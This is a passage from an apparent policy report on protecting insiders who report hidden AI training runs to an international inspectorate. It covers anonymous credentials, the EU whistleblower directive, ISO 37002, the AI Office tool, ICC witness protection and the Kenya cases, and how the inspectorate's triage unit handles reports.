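where *c* is a public label such as the lab's name and the current quarter. It also gives a zero-knowledge proof that *t* comes from the secret in a valid credential. Two reports with the same tag in the same quarter come from the same credential, while different tags mean different credentials. The tag alone does not reveal who the holder is.

If the label changes every day, one person can pose as ninety people over a quarter, but if it never changes, the tag becomes a permanent pseudonym. A separate label for each suspected violation might be best, but somebody would have to decide which reports concern the same violation before seeing them. Changing the label each quarter is cruder but simpler.

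A tag protects a source only while the secret used to make it stays secret. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a public statement, uses a related technique for people who sign by e-mail. It stores their verified e-mail domain and a keyed fingerprint of the address, and removes the full address from the signature record seven days after moderators approve or reject the signature. Someone who stole only the fingerprints would learn little, but anyone who also had the key could calculate the fingerprint of every address on a staff list and look for matches. That risk is acceptable for a public declaration, but an inspectorate that used this technique would be keeping a file that could identify its sources.

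Tags derived from an e-mail's text have a similar flaw. Londhe and colleagues warn that the mail server that received the e-mail can compute the same tag and link it to a user. They describe this as a tension between anonymity and uniqueness.

Tags also weaken the unconditional anonymity of ring signatures. If the inspected state seized all twelve suspects' private keys, it could calculate each suspect's tag and compare it with the tag on a stolen report, whereas without tags the keys would not reveal who signed. The remedy is to give every holder a separate secret for each quarter and have the device delete it automatically when the quarter ends. All devices must do this, because if only one secret were missing, its absence would point to its owner.

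### A credential for every employee

Most of the difficulties so far arise because the source has to adapt something the employer controls. An international agreement could instead require every covered lab to let all its employees and contractors enrol for a credential. Having one would then be no more suspicious than having a staff badge.

The inspectorate is best placed to issue the credentials, because a lab or government could leave out the twelve people who know about the hidden run. The inspectorate could enrol people during the compulsory private interviews, after checking each person against the staff list and an identity document. Each employee would choose a random passphrase, from which a computer would derive a private key and a public key. The inspectorate would keep the public key, and the employee would need to remember only the passphrase. A state that searched everyone at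 the exit would find nothing to confiscate, though it could still demand the passphrase under interrogation.

The harm the issuer's records could do depends on who creates the secret. If the inspectorate generated each secret and kept a copy, a thief could use the file to match every tag to a name. If employees generate their own, on a computer that keeps no copy, the file contains only names and public keys. A ring signature is designed to stay anonymous even when everyone knows whose key is whose. Collecting as little as possible also limits the damage if the inspectorate breaks its own rules. By contrast, the European Citizens' Initiative, the EU's official petition system, requires signers in 18 of the 27 member states to give a state authority their national identifier or passport number along with their name and address, according to IPTF's *Resilient Civic Participation*.

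A dishonest issuer could also show one suspect a list of keys that differs slightly from everyone else's. A signature over that list would identify the suspect, however long the list was. Blind signatures have the same weakness if the issuer uses a separate signing key for one person. The inspectorate should therefore publish a single list for each lab in a permanent public log, so that employees and outside experts can check that everyone is using the same one. The list should contain only keys, because the names of a lab's staff would be valuable to foreign intelligence services.

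False members cause two kinds of harm. An issuer that adds 30 invented people to the training team's list of 150 can send 30 reports that appear independent. The list also overstates each source's protection, because it shows 180 possible signers when only 150 exist. Enrolling people face to face makes it hard for a lab to add false members, because it would have to produce a person for each key. Face-to-face enrolment doesn't stop the inspectorate's own staff from adding them, and an accused government will suspect the staff of inventing sources to justify an inspection. The agreement could also require the lab to approve every enrolment, but the lab could then exclude people. A better safeguard is to publish the number of keys so that the lab can compare it with its headcount and object to extra members without being able to veto real ones.

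Staff also join and leave. Moser and Louistisserand (2026) discuss the same difficulty with petitions, where the set of eligible signers can change over many months, whereas voting systems generally assume a fixed electorate. If the inspectorate updated its list each time someone joined, a source who signed with Tuesday's list would reveal that they had joined before Wednesday. Updating it once a quarter would hide this, but new staff would have to wait to be added. Keeping recent leavers on a separate list would let them report without passing as current employees, but that list might be dangerously short.

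Moser and Louistisserand also point out that most voting protocols that hide who took part assume an anonymous channel, which is a strong assumption. Credentials for anonymous reporting need such a channel too, because even the best credential will not protect an employee whose phone records show a connection to the inspectorate.

### How narrow a role to prove

A credential could state the holder's team as well as their employer. The inspectorate would take a report about training more seriously from one of the 150 people on the main training team than from one of 5,000 staff, most of whom know nothing about it. But the narrower claim leaves fewer people who could have made it. If an investigator had no other evidence, the chance that any given team member was the source would rise from 0.02% to 0.67%.

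The contents of a report usually reveal more about the source's identity than the proof of employer or role does. If a report mentions a hidden training run that only twelve people knew about, the source must be one of those twelve, even if the report carries a ring signature that any of 5,000 people could have produced. Proving membership of the training team would then reveal little more if all twelve belong to it. If only eight do, the proof narrows the suspects to those eight.

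Proof of a narrow role does the most harm to a source whose report carefully avoids identifying them. Suppose the report mentions only the data centre's unexplained power use, which 400 employees and contractors could have noticed. Proving membership of the training team would rule out all the technicians and leave mainly the people who knew what the power was for. The source should prove only that they belong to the lab or one of its contractors, and rely on the power records to convince the inspectors.

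Nobody would issue a credential for knowing about a secret violation, so the twelve have no official way to prove that they know about it. One of them could build a ring from the twelve public keys, if they could find out which keys belonged to the group, but the ring would give the inspectorate, and anyone who stole its files, a list of people to question. If the source didn't know that someone was involved, that person's key would be missing, and the ring would reveal the gap in the source's knowledge. The reporting software should therefore offer only standard groups, such as the whole lab or a large official team, and not make proofs for anything smaller.

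## What the EU directive and ISO 37002 require of a reporting channel

Once a report arrives, the source's safety depends on how the recipients handle it. No treaty sets rules for an AI inspectorate, but two documents cover similar situations. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum rules for authorities that receive reports about breaches of EU law. ISO 37002, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, offers guidance to any organisation. Both deal mainly with employers who might punish a worker for reporting, and the directive relies on courts to stop them.

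### The duties in the directive

Each member state must name authorities to receive reports from people who learn of a breach through their work. They may report to the authority without telling their employer first, which suits a source who doesn't want to leave an internal complaint that investigators could find.

The directive requires the authority's channel to be "independent and autonomous". Under its narrow definition, a channel qualifies if it keeps reports complete, unaltered and confidential, prevents unauthorised staff from accessing them, and stores information durably enough for later investigation. A ministry could meet that definition because it doesn't require independence from the government.

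Specially trained staff must handle the reports. If another employee receives one by mistake, they must forward it unaltered and must not reveal who sent it. People must be able to report in writing or by voice, and to meet staff if they ask.

The authority must acknowledge a report within seven days, unless the source asks it not to or it reasonably believes that an acknowledgement would put the source's identity at risk. It then has three months, or six in justified cases, to give the source feedback on what it has done or plans to do and why. It must record every report, keep the record no longer than is necessary and proportionate, and review its procedures at least every three years.

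Only staff authorised to receive or follow up reports may know who the source is, unless the source explicitly consents. The same rule covers any information from which somebody could deduce the source's identity, even indirectly. In a small team, many details could identify the source. Only three people at the invented lab opened the incriminating file, so any detail found only in that file would count as identifying information.

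The one exception to this secrecy is that EU or national law can require disclosure where an official investigation or court case makes it necessary and proportionate, for instance so that accused people can defend themselves. The authority must first warn the source and explain its reasons in writing, unless this would jeopardise the case.

### Anonymous reports and state secrets

The directive lets each member state decide whether its authorities must accept and follow up anonymous reports. People who report anonymously and are later identified have the same protection against retaliation as those who report under their own names.

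The gap for state secrets is much more serious for an inspectorate. The directive leaves member states responsible for national security and does not affect their laws on classified information. It normally protects a source who reports a breach from liability for breaking a duty of secrecy, but this protection has the same limits. If the government behind the hidden training run classified the file, the source could no longer rely on the directive as a defence against prosecution for disclosing it.

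The directive also leaves a gap for people who report to an international inspectorate, because it protects only those who report to national authorities or EU bodies. An engineer in Germany who reported to the inspectorate would probably need protection from a separate German law.

### ISO 37002 and the value of a certificate

ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), as ISO 37002 is titled, applies to organisations of any type or size, so a treaty body could use it. It divides the work into four steps:

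1. Receive the report.
2. Assess it. Staff carry out triage, which means sorting reports by the likelihood and severity of the harm, and also judge the risk that somebody will retaliate against the source.
3. Address it, by dealing with the wrongdoing while protecting both the source and the people whom the report accuses.
4. Conclude the case.

The principles of trust, impartiality and protection apply throughout. Impartiality would be the hardest for a treaty body, because many of its staff would be citizens of the states it inspects or of their rivals. Protection also requires care, because ISO's definition of harmful conduct towards a whistleblower includes failing to take reasonable care to prevent harm. An inspectorate could therefore be at fault if it exposed a source by asking a clumsy question.

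ISO's definition of anonymity is weaker than an inspectorate needs. It requires only that the source does not disclose their identity, so a report would count as anonymous even if the recipient's server had logged the sender's internet address.

ISO 37002 contains guidelines rather than requirements, so auditors have no fixed set of obligations to certify an organisation against. A consultant could still assess how closely an organisation follows it. GlobalSpec's catalogue listed the 2021 edition as current in mid-2026.

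A favourable assessment would show that the organisation had a written policy, trained staff and orderly records when the assessor visited, but not whether any of those staff worked for an intelligence service. The assessment would also give more people a reason to look at case files. The inspectorate could reduce that risk by having the assessors follow invented reports through the system instead of real ones.

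### The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool

The closest existing example is the reporting channel that the EU AI Office opened in November 2025. The office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* invites reports from people with a professional connection to a provider of such models, or of other AI systems that the office supervises. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those eligible. They can write anonymously in any official EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Everyone else has to use a separate form, the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires identification and contact details.

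The directive is addressed to member states, and the AI Office adopted the directive's confidentiality standards voluntarily. In *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports insiders at AI companies, calls this unprecedented for an EU-level body. AIWI had advised on the channel's policies, so it is not a neutral judge. Three staff members at the AI Office receive all reports, and they need the source's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties.

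The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, slightly longer than the directive's seven days, and to decide within 14 working days whether a case falls within its powers. Its feedback deadlines are the same as the directive's.

AIWI describes the platform as "ISO-certified" without naming the standard. The certificate is more likely for information security in general than for ISO 37002. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* links to a form on integrityline.app, which is not an EU domain, so an outside vendor seems to host the form. An inspectorate should avoid this arrangement.

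People outside the EU can also use the tool. An engineer in California would get the same confidentiality as one in Paris, but no EU protection against dismissal. Koivula and Koch explain in their guide to the directive for AI insiders that this protection applies only if the working relationship falls under EU law, regardless of citizenship. AIWI notes that some US employees might gain protection by separately telling the Securities and Exchange Commission that their company had misled shareholders.

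For its first eight months, the tool protected whistleblowers mainly through confidentiality. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission's warning that people who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the Act had no legal protection against retaliation. Other EU laws, such as those on product safety, already covered some reports.

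Protection for all reports of breaches of the Act began on schedule on 2 August 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments adopted in July postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028 but left the article on whistleblowers unchanged. Protection in practice may still vary between countries. Koivula and Koch cite a 2024 Commission report which found that several member states needed to improve their laws against retaliation. They also consider it unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. A report of a hidden training run could therefore go unprotected if the lab never released the resulting model.

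The AI Office can put pressure on companies directly. Since August it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. An inspectorate would have to rely on governments for most of this power.

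The Commission's page gives no usage figures for the tool, so it is hard to judge whether insiders trust it. AIWI found the promised protections encouraging but could not verify them in practice.

### California's law and the US bill

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, protects a narrower group: employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law to the state's Attorney General, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company who can investigate. A data-centre technician who noticed unexplained power use would probably fall outside that group. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish anonymised yearly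 figures on reports, which should provide some evidence of use. The EU tool lacks such evidence.

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators introduced in May 2025, would apply across the United States and cover contractors. It would protect people who report to federal authorities, Congress or their employer, and would let those who suffer retaliation seek reinstatement and double back pay. The bill focuses on these remedies and would not create a dedicated reporting channel like the EU's.

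Neither SB 53 nor the bill lists an international body among the protected recipients. If the United States joined an AI agreement, Congress would have to add the inspectorate.

### Which duties suit a treaty body

If the lab is deceiving its government, nearly all of the directive could apply, because the government has good reason to protect the source and its courts can punish the employer. The table assumes the harder case, in which the government is helping the lab hide the violation.

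| Duty in the directive | Would it work? | What the inspectorate should change |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Yes, but the definition is too weak | Require independence from governments, including those of member states |
| Trained staff | Yes | Add training on forged reports, and divide the duties so that nobody handles a whole case alone |
| Acknowledgement within seven days | Yes | Leave it in the anonymous inbox and never send it to a phone or e-mail address |
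| Feedback within three months | Partly | Reply sooner, but don't reveal planned inspections |
| Telephone line and meetings on request | No | Use encrypted channels and interviews that everyone must attend |
| Secrecy of identity | Yes | Drop the exception for national law |
| Record of every report | Partly | Record less and delete it earlier |
| Review every three years | Yes | Also review after any suspected exposure of a source |
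| Ban on retaliation | No | Offer help the state cannot block, such as asylum for a source who gets out |

Feedback is risky because the source may be working for the government and trying to learn the inspectors' plans. The inspectorate can safely confirm that somebody has read the report and ask for missing facts. It should describe its actions only once the lab knows about them anyway. Three months is too long to wait for a first substantive reply, since a training run could finish in that time.

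If the exception to secrecy covered disclosures required by the inspected state's law, that state could open an investigation into the leak and demand the source's name. The treaty should therefore forbid the inspectorate to disclose a source's identity, even when a national law requires it.

The accused lab still needs a fair chance to reply. The directive gives accused people the right to see their file, which could expose a source if the report were in it. The amended AI Act partly solves this by letting companies under investigation see the AI Office's file except for confidential information and internal documents, but the office may still disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. An inspectorate should go further and accuse a lab only on evidence its own inspectors have gathered. The lab could then challenge all that evidence without seeing the report.

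Even statistics can help identify a reporter. The directive requires member states to send the Commission yearly figures on reports and investigations, if they hold such figures centrally. If the inspectorate announced that it had received one report about a country with a single large lab, the government would know that someone there had made a report. A worldwide total published once a year would reveal much less.

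The ban on retaliation depends most heavily on courts. Under the directive, if a worker shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. This is a strong rule in an ordinary employment dispute, but an anonymous source would have to give up their anonymity to use it. A court controlled by a complicit government might treat the source's admission that they made the report as a confession to espionage. If the lab dismissed all twelve people who knew about the hidden run, the eleven who had stayed silent could not use the presumption, because they had made no report.

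### Should the inspectorate adopt the standards anyway?

The main argument for adopting the directive's duties is that they address ordinary failures in many reporting channels without adding much work. Reports sit unread, staff gossip, or a source hears nothing and gives up. A prompt acknowledgement would also reassure sources who doubt that anyone will act on what they say, as many in Beri and Baker's sample did. EU governments have already accepted these duties, and the AI Office has shown that a body can adopt them voluntarily, so an inspectorate would not have to wait for its members to negotiate new rules.

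The case against using familiar standards is that they could make sources less careful. An engineer who reads that the channel meets EU standards may assume that it also provides EU legal protection, and sign their name. If the government then arrested the engineer, others would be less willing to report. As an invented example, if news of the arrest cut each of the twelve people's chance of reporting from 5% to 0.5%, the inspectorate's chance of hearing about the hidden run would fall from 46% to about 6%. In this example, one false assurance of protection could lose the inspectorate more reports than it had gained through years of good administration.

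This objection applies much more to the promise of protection than to the procedures. The inspectorate should adopt the rules that its own staff can follow, with the changes above, but should not describe the channel as compliant with the directive. The first page of the reporting form should state that the inspectorate cannot prevent dismissal or arrest, and should advise anyone whose government may be involved not to give a name. If a country has a law protecting reports to the inspectorate, the page can describe that law and its exceptions for classified information. The warning will deter some people from reporting, but those who do report will be better able to judge what to leave out.

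## How existing international bodies receive confidential information

International bodies have received confidential information for decades through three kinds of channel, which people often confuse. A staff hotline takes complaints about the organisation's own people. A public evidence channel takes information about crimes or violations that others committed. Intelligence sharing lets one government tell the organisation what it knows about another. An engineer reporting a hidden training run needs a public evidence channel, but the existing ones offer little protection against a government trying to find the source.

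### Hotlines for staff misconduct

The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) investigates wrongdoing by UN personnel, including sexual exploitation and procurement violations, according to OIOS's *What we investigate*. Anyone can report to it through an online form, by post or by calling a New York number at any hour. UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, asks people who want to stay anonymous to consider giving contact details under an alias, in case investigators have questions.

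A UN circular (2016) obliges staff to report possible fraud and the Secretariat to protect their confidentiality. According to UN Today, if the staff member who reported agrees, the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) tells the UN's Ethics Office about the report, which can then guard against retaliation. This works because the UN employs both the person who reports and the manager who might punish them, so it can step in when an appraisal looks unfair.

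An AI inspectorate would have no such power over a lab. It would still need a hotline for its own staff, such as a translator who notices a colleague copying reports, and it should keep that hotline separate from the channel for sources. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, already separates the two. Its *Annual report of the Head of the Independent Oversight Mechanism* (2025) describes an office for internal investigations that is separate from the court's public evidence portal.

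The World Bank's integrity office takes allegations against Bank staff and against companies working on Bank-financed projects through the same online form. The office reports directly to the Bank's President, under the oversight of a committee of the board, according to the World Bank's *Integrity Vice Presidency*. It accepts anonymous complaints, but the World Bank's *Why should I report a concern?* tells anonymous sources to give at least one reliable way to contact them, preferably e-mail, and suggests opening a new account for the purpose. A new account may be enough to hide the source from a dishonest contractor, but a government could ask the e-mail provider who opened it. A source can also ask to be a "confidential witness", in which case the office undertakes not to disclose anything that might identify them.

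Mayer Brown's *The World Bank Group* (2026) reports that the Bank's integrity office received 4,268 complaints in the year to June 2025, considered 371 of them actionable and opened 65 external investigations, or about one for every 66 complaints. It also submitted 19 cases for sanctions and about as many settlements. These results depend on the Bank's power to bar a company from its contracts without asking any government, a power that an inspectorate would lack. Other development banks also recognise many of its bans.

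### Evidence from the public

The ICC's portal, OTPLink, replaced several older systems with a single entry point. According to *ICC Prosecutor Karim A.A. Khan KC announces launch of advanced evidence submission*, people can upload files from any device with a web browser or send them by e-mail. The system records each step in the handling of a file so that the prosecutor can later show that nobody altered it. Machine-learning software helps staff review submissions.

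The International Criminal Court's online portal received 83,119 submissions between September 2024 and September 2025, about 228 a day, according to the court's *Report on the activities of the International Criminal Court* (2025). More than half concerned a situation that the prosecutor was already examining, but only 3,373 (4%) contained directly relevant information on crimes within the court's jurisdiction. At ten minutes per submission, one person would need 38 hours to review a day's submissions. An inspectorate with an equally open portal would probably receive far more complaints about chatbots than reports of hidden training runs. That volume would make proof of a reporter's employment more valuable.

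An inspectorate could copy the single entry point and the record of handling, but not the court's requirement that senders identify themselves. Dawn's *ICC sets up portal for submission of evidence of Israeli war crimes* quotes the prosecutor's office as requiring "an identifiable sender". A criminal court usually needs witnesses who can testify and has to disclose evidence to the accused. An inspectorate has less need for names because it can send its own inspectors to check a report. The court's language rules would also exclude some sources. The Coalition for the ICC's *How to file a communication to the ICC-Prosecutor* advises people to write in English or French, or failing that in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish. The office may attempt an informal translation from any other language, so an engineer writing in Korean could not rely on getting one.

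The prosecutor can also use the portal to seek information from insiders. Mateo (2024), in *ICC opens portal for submitting drug war info*, reports that the prosecutor invited current and former police officers and officials in the Philippines to submit information about the killings in former president Rodrigo Duterte's war on drugs. Duterte had left office in 2022, and in March 2025 his successor's government arrested him and sent him to The Hague. Insiders had less to fear from the state than they would have had during his presidency.

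The UN's mechanism for Syria shows that an international body can gather evidence without the accused government's cooperation. The General Assembly created it in December 2016 to collect and preserve evidence of serious crimes for courts elsewhere to use, but it cannot prosecute anyone itself. It had no access to Syria until Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, so it worked from Geneva with material from refugees, activists, other governments and UN bodies. Prosecutors in more than a dozen countries have sent it hundreds of requests for help.

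The mechanism asks people who supply evidence to consent to how it shares their material, and it does not give evidence to courts that might impose the death penalty. An inspectorate could adopt a stricter consent rule, with a reporting form that lets a source forbid it to show the report to any government, or allow it to pass on only the location of a data centre.

### What nuclear and chemical inspectors can accept

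The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may use information from open sources and third parties, such as a letter from a nuclear engineer, as well as from the states it inspects. But it has no well-known channel for such letters, and its most important outside information has usually come from governments. Scher and colleagues cite the satellite images and documents that states supplied about Iran's undeclared enrichment, and the intelligence that led the agency to demand a special inspection in North Korea. North Korea refused the inspection and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

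Scher and colleagues point out that nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the IAEA's safeguards agreements protects informants from their own government. Informants have only whatever protection their country's laws provide. If a state tried an engineer for espionage after the engineer wrote to the IAEA, the agency would have no right under those agreements to object.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) gives individuals even less of a role. Only a member state can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and none did in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors may interview a site's staff, but only with representatives of the inspected state present. The OPCW's fact-finding mission in Syria did interview witnesses and accept videos and samples from people outside the government. It often did this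 in neighbouring countries, and could do so because those witnesses had already fled.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow researchers' home states to oversee interviews with them, to prevent misconduct. So the researchers would be no freer to speak than the Iraqi scientists were in 2003.

Intelligence sharing usually hides the original source better, because the government that recruited the source can remove identifying details before passing the information on. Intelligence services also commonly forbid recipients to share their material without permission. The inspectorate could give individual sources the same right, but the draft treaty makes this difficult. One clause requires the treaty's technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but another requires it to give the United States and China all the information it receives and forbids it to "filter or withhold"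 anything from them. Unless the negotiators added an exception, both governments would see the reports about themselves.

### The Kenya cases

The ICC's attempt to try Kenya's leaders is the best evidence of what happens when witnesses live within reach of the accused. More than 1,000 people died in violence after the country's disputed election of December 2007, and the prosecutor charged prominent figures from both sides. In March 2013, two of the accused, Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, were elected president and deputy president on a joint ticket, so anyone who testified against them would be accusing the leaders of the government.

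The cases collapsed one by one. The prosecutor dropped the charges against Francis Muthaura, a former head of the civil service, that same month, after an important witness admitted taking bribes. She said that other potential witnesses had died or were too frightened to testify. In December 2014 she withdrew the charges against Kenyatta. She had asked the government for records such as his bank statements and phone data, and the judges later found that Kenya had failed in its duty to cooperate. The case against Ruto and the radio presenter Joshua Sang ended in April 2016 without a verdict. The prosecutor counted 17 people who had agreed to testify and then withdrew. One judge declared a mistrial because of witness interference and political meddling.

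Kenyatta and Ruto denied the charges, and no court has found that either of them arranged the interference. The ICC did issue warrants against three other Kenyans. It accused the journalist Walter Barasa of offering witnesses money to withdraw, and Philip Kipkoech Bett and the lawyer Paul Gicheru of taking part in a scheme to corrupt several more witnesses. Gicheru surrendered in 2020 and stood trial, but died before the judges reached a verdict. Barasa and Bett were still on the ICC's list of outstanding warrants in autumn 2025, twelve years after the court issued Barasa's.

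Hiding witnesses' names gave them limited protection at the International Criminal Court. When the first witness against William Ruto testified in September 2013, the court hid her face and distorted her voice, but people soon posted what they said was her name on social media. Her testimony described a particular place and event, so neighbours could work out who had been there.

Bribery deserves as much attention as violence. Anonymity protects against both, because nobody can single out a witness to bribe without knowing who the witness is. But a government with a short enough list of possible witnesses can bribe everyone on it. At the invented lab, it could promote all twelve people who know about the hidden run and remind them of their duty of secrecy, without learning which of them was thinking of writing to the inspectorate.

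### What the court changed

In November 2013, the International Criminal Court's member states amended its rules to let judges consider a witness's earlier recorded statement if interference had stopped the witness from testifying or led them to change their account. The trial of Ruto and Sang had begun eleven weeks earlier. The trial judges admitted five witnesses' statements under the new rule, but in February 2016 the appeal judges excluded them because the court could not apply the amendment retroactively to the defendants' disadvantage. The case ended two months later.

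From 2012 the prosecutor's office also aimed to gather more evidence before bringing charges, and to depend less on witnesses by using documents, phone data and forensic work. It more actively pursued people who interfered with witnesses, and in 2016 the court convicted five people of such offences in a case from the Central African Republic. But the maximum sentence is five years, which may not deter someone protecting a head of state, and the court needs governments to make the arrests.

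These reforms do more to keep a trial going after it loses a witness than to help the witness. An inspectorate that relies on its own inspectors' findings never needs its source to testify, but it should adopt the idea behind the rule on recorded statements. If a source later retracts a report as a mistake, the inspectors should consider that someone may have forced the retraction, and still check the data centre's power records.

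### Relocating witnesses

When a witness is in serious danger at home, the ICC can move them to another country. By September 2025 the court had protected or relocated a total of 137 witnesses and victims, up from 119 the year before. It estimated that they had 616 dependants, based on its historical average of 4.5 each. At that average, an inspectorate that relocated one source would have to find homes for five or six people. If it had to relocate all twelve suspects at the invented lab, it would have to find homes for 66.

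The main difficulty in relocating witnesses is finding countries willing to take them. The ICC's *Report of the Court on Cooperation* (2024) counts 24 relocation agreements, when the court had 124 member states. Several signatories had taken no witnesses, and the court asked them to accept "even only one family per year". It signed no new agreements in the following twelve months. Governments that did answer requests from the court's headquarters took 36 days on average. That figure covers every kind of request, and urgent protection cases may move faster, but a source who learns that the police are coming may have only hours.

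A powerful state can also disrupt the protection programme. On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the ICC as an institution, having already sanctioned individual judges and prosecutors. The court's president, who is under sanctions herself, told the General Assembly by recorded message that the measures affected victims, witnesses and the court's partners as well as its staff (Akane, 2026, *Presentation of the Court’s Annual Report to the United Nations*). A relocated family needs money for rent, school fees and flights, but many banks will refuse payments from an organisation under US sanctions. An AI inspectorate might have to protect sources from the United States, so it should hold a relocation fund in several currencies and at banks with little business in any one great power.

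The agreement should also set in advance how many families each state will accept. As an illustration, if 20 states each promised on joining to accept two families a year, the inspectorate would have 40 places a year and would not have to plead for each one after an emergency had begun. A fixed quota would avoid the weakness of the ICC's agreements, under which a state can sign and then accept nobody.

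### Asylum for an AI engineer

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains the most detailed plan for protecting AI whistleblowers abroad. Countries that joined would offer sources and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, issue them safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate their journeys. The treaty would prohibit punishing whistleblowers, and members would have to prevent retaliation, including dismissal, visa cancellation and imprisonment. They would also have to treat any contract that forbids whistleblowing as void. The protection would extend to close associates whom a report puts at risk.

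Existing refugee law is a weak basis for granting asylum to AI whistleblowers. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people who have a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons such as their political opinions, and only once they are outside their own country. A government could reply that it is prosecuting a whistleblower for revealing secrets, as any state would. Scher and colleagues accept that the convention may need an amendment or a supplementary agreement that makes AI whistleblowing a qualifying cause. They cite precedents from the Cold War and its aftermath. A 1949 US law let in up to 100 defectors a year, with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union who had worked in fields such as nuclear and biological weapons.

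Those programmes set a precedent, but they served the interests of the country that ran them, and relocating the inspectorate's sources carries the same risk. Most ICC witnesses struggle to find a country that will accept them, whereas several governments would compete for a frontier AI engineer. The engineer's own government could then claim that the engineer made the report in exchange for a foreign job, and the receiving state might extract technical secrets unrelated to the violation. The inspectorate should therefore place sources in countries without a frontier lab, and those countries should promise that their intelligence services will not question them. Scher and colleagues raise a similar concern that paying whistleblowers could look like rewarding citizens for defecting. A guaranteed income that roughly replaces the lost salary would be easier to defend than a reward, and would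 give people less reason to invent a violation.

It is harder for a source to leave the country than to enter an embassy. A safe-conduct document is useful only if border guards honour it, and a government that is hiding a training run may ignore that obligation too. An embassy can shelter someone but cannot get them to the airport. The Peruvian politician Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre entered Colombia's embassy in Lima in January 1949 and stayed for five years before Peru let him leave. The safest time to leave is during an ordinary trip abroad, such as to a conference, but the source's family would have to travel too, and a careful state may allow only one of them out at a time.

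Leaving also reveals to the government who wrote the report. If one of the twelve disappears to a country with a relocation agreement the week before an inspection, the lab can identify the source and prepare for the inspection. The inspectorate should inspect before relocating any source who can safely wait, and should treat relocation as an emergency measure for people the state already suspects. The departure may take some suspicion off the other eleven, but it increases suspicion of anyone who was close to the source. Relatives who stay behind are in the most danger, because the government can threaten them to make the source come back or withdraw the report.

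## Who reads the reports: staff, access and spies

Relocation cannot undo a leak from inside the inspectorate. Somebody has to read each report, and a government can bribe or threaten any reader, or plant one of its own. The triage unit reads the reports first. Its staff receive them, judge their urgency and decide who else sees them.

The unit's main protection is compartmentation, meaning each person sees only what their task requires. If each reader has a 1% chance of secretly working for a government, a report that 30 people read has a 26% chance of reaching at least one spy, compared with about 2% for a report that two people read.

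The unit should also keep names and contact details in one file and reports in another, linked only by a random case number, so that a thief needs both files to match a person to a report. But a list of names is dangerous on its own, because it shows who contacted the inspectorate, and that may be enough for a security service that acts on suspicion. The unit should therefore ask for a name only when the source wants something that requires one, such as relocation. Separate files also don't protect a source whose report reveals who they are, so someone has to remove the identifying details before more people read it.

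### One report's path through the unit

Suppose the source at the hypothetical lab reports that a data centre used far more power in March than the lab had declared, and includes in the report a paragraph copied from the file that only three people opened.

| Step | Who does it | What they see | What two people must agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Two readers | The full report and any proof of employment | Opening the report, and how urgent it is |
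| Removal of identifying detail | The same two readers | The full report | That many people could have supplied the facts in the summary |
| Technical assessment | One analyst | The summary and the inspectorate's own records of the site | Nothing |
| Decision | Two senior officials from different countries | The analyst's assessment | Whether to act |

The two readers use an offline machine that opens a report only when both have entered their keys, so neither can browse the archive alone. The keys could also be split among outside institutions. One reader writes a summary that gives the site, the month and the unexplained power use, and leaves out the copied paragraph. The other tries to work out from the summary who could have written the report, and can refuse to release the summary. About 400 people could have noticed the power use, so the second reader releases this one. The analyst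 then compares it with the lab's declaration and with satellite images. Any question for the source goes back through the two readers, because a question can reveal what the inspectorate already knows.

When two people read reports together, neither can bury or invent one without the other's help. Either can still leak a report alone, so adding a second reader slightly increases that risk. Pairs therefore make sense at intake, where suppression and forgery are the main dangers, but a second analyst would need a better justification.

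Removing details from a report can also remove its most important information. The copied paragraph might show that the hidden run used a new training method, and a reader without technical knowledge could mistake this for background and cut it, so at least one reader in each pair should be an engineer.

Compartmentation can also keep colleagues from noticing that they are working on the same thing. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for banned weapons from 1991 to 1998. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced it, reports that UNSCOM teams sometimes arrived at a site at the same time, or visited a supposedly new site that colleagues inspected regularly. A triage unit could reduce this confusion with an index of sites and dates that shows case numbers but no text.

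### Secrecy and sharing in the draft treaty

Compartmentation does little to protect sources if a treaty obliges the inspectorate to hand over its files. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has this flaw, because Article X promises to protect sources' identities but gives the United States and China all the technical body's information. The promise also has an exception for when disclosure is "strictly necessary".

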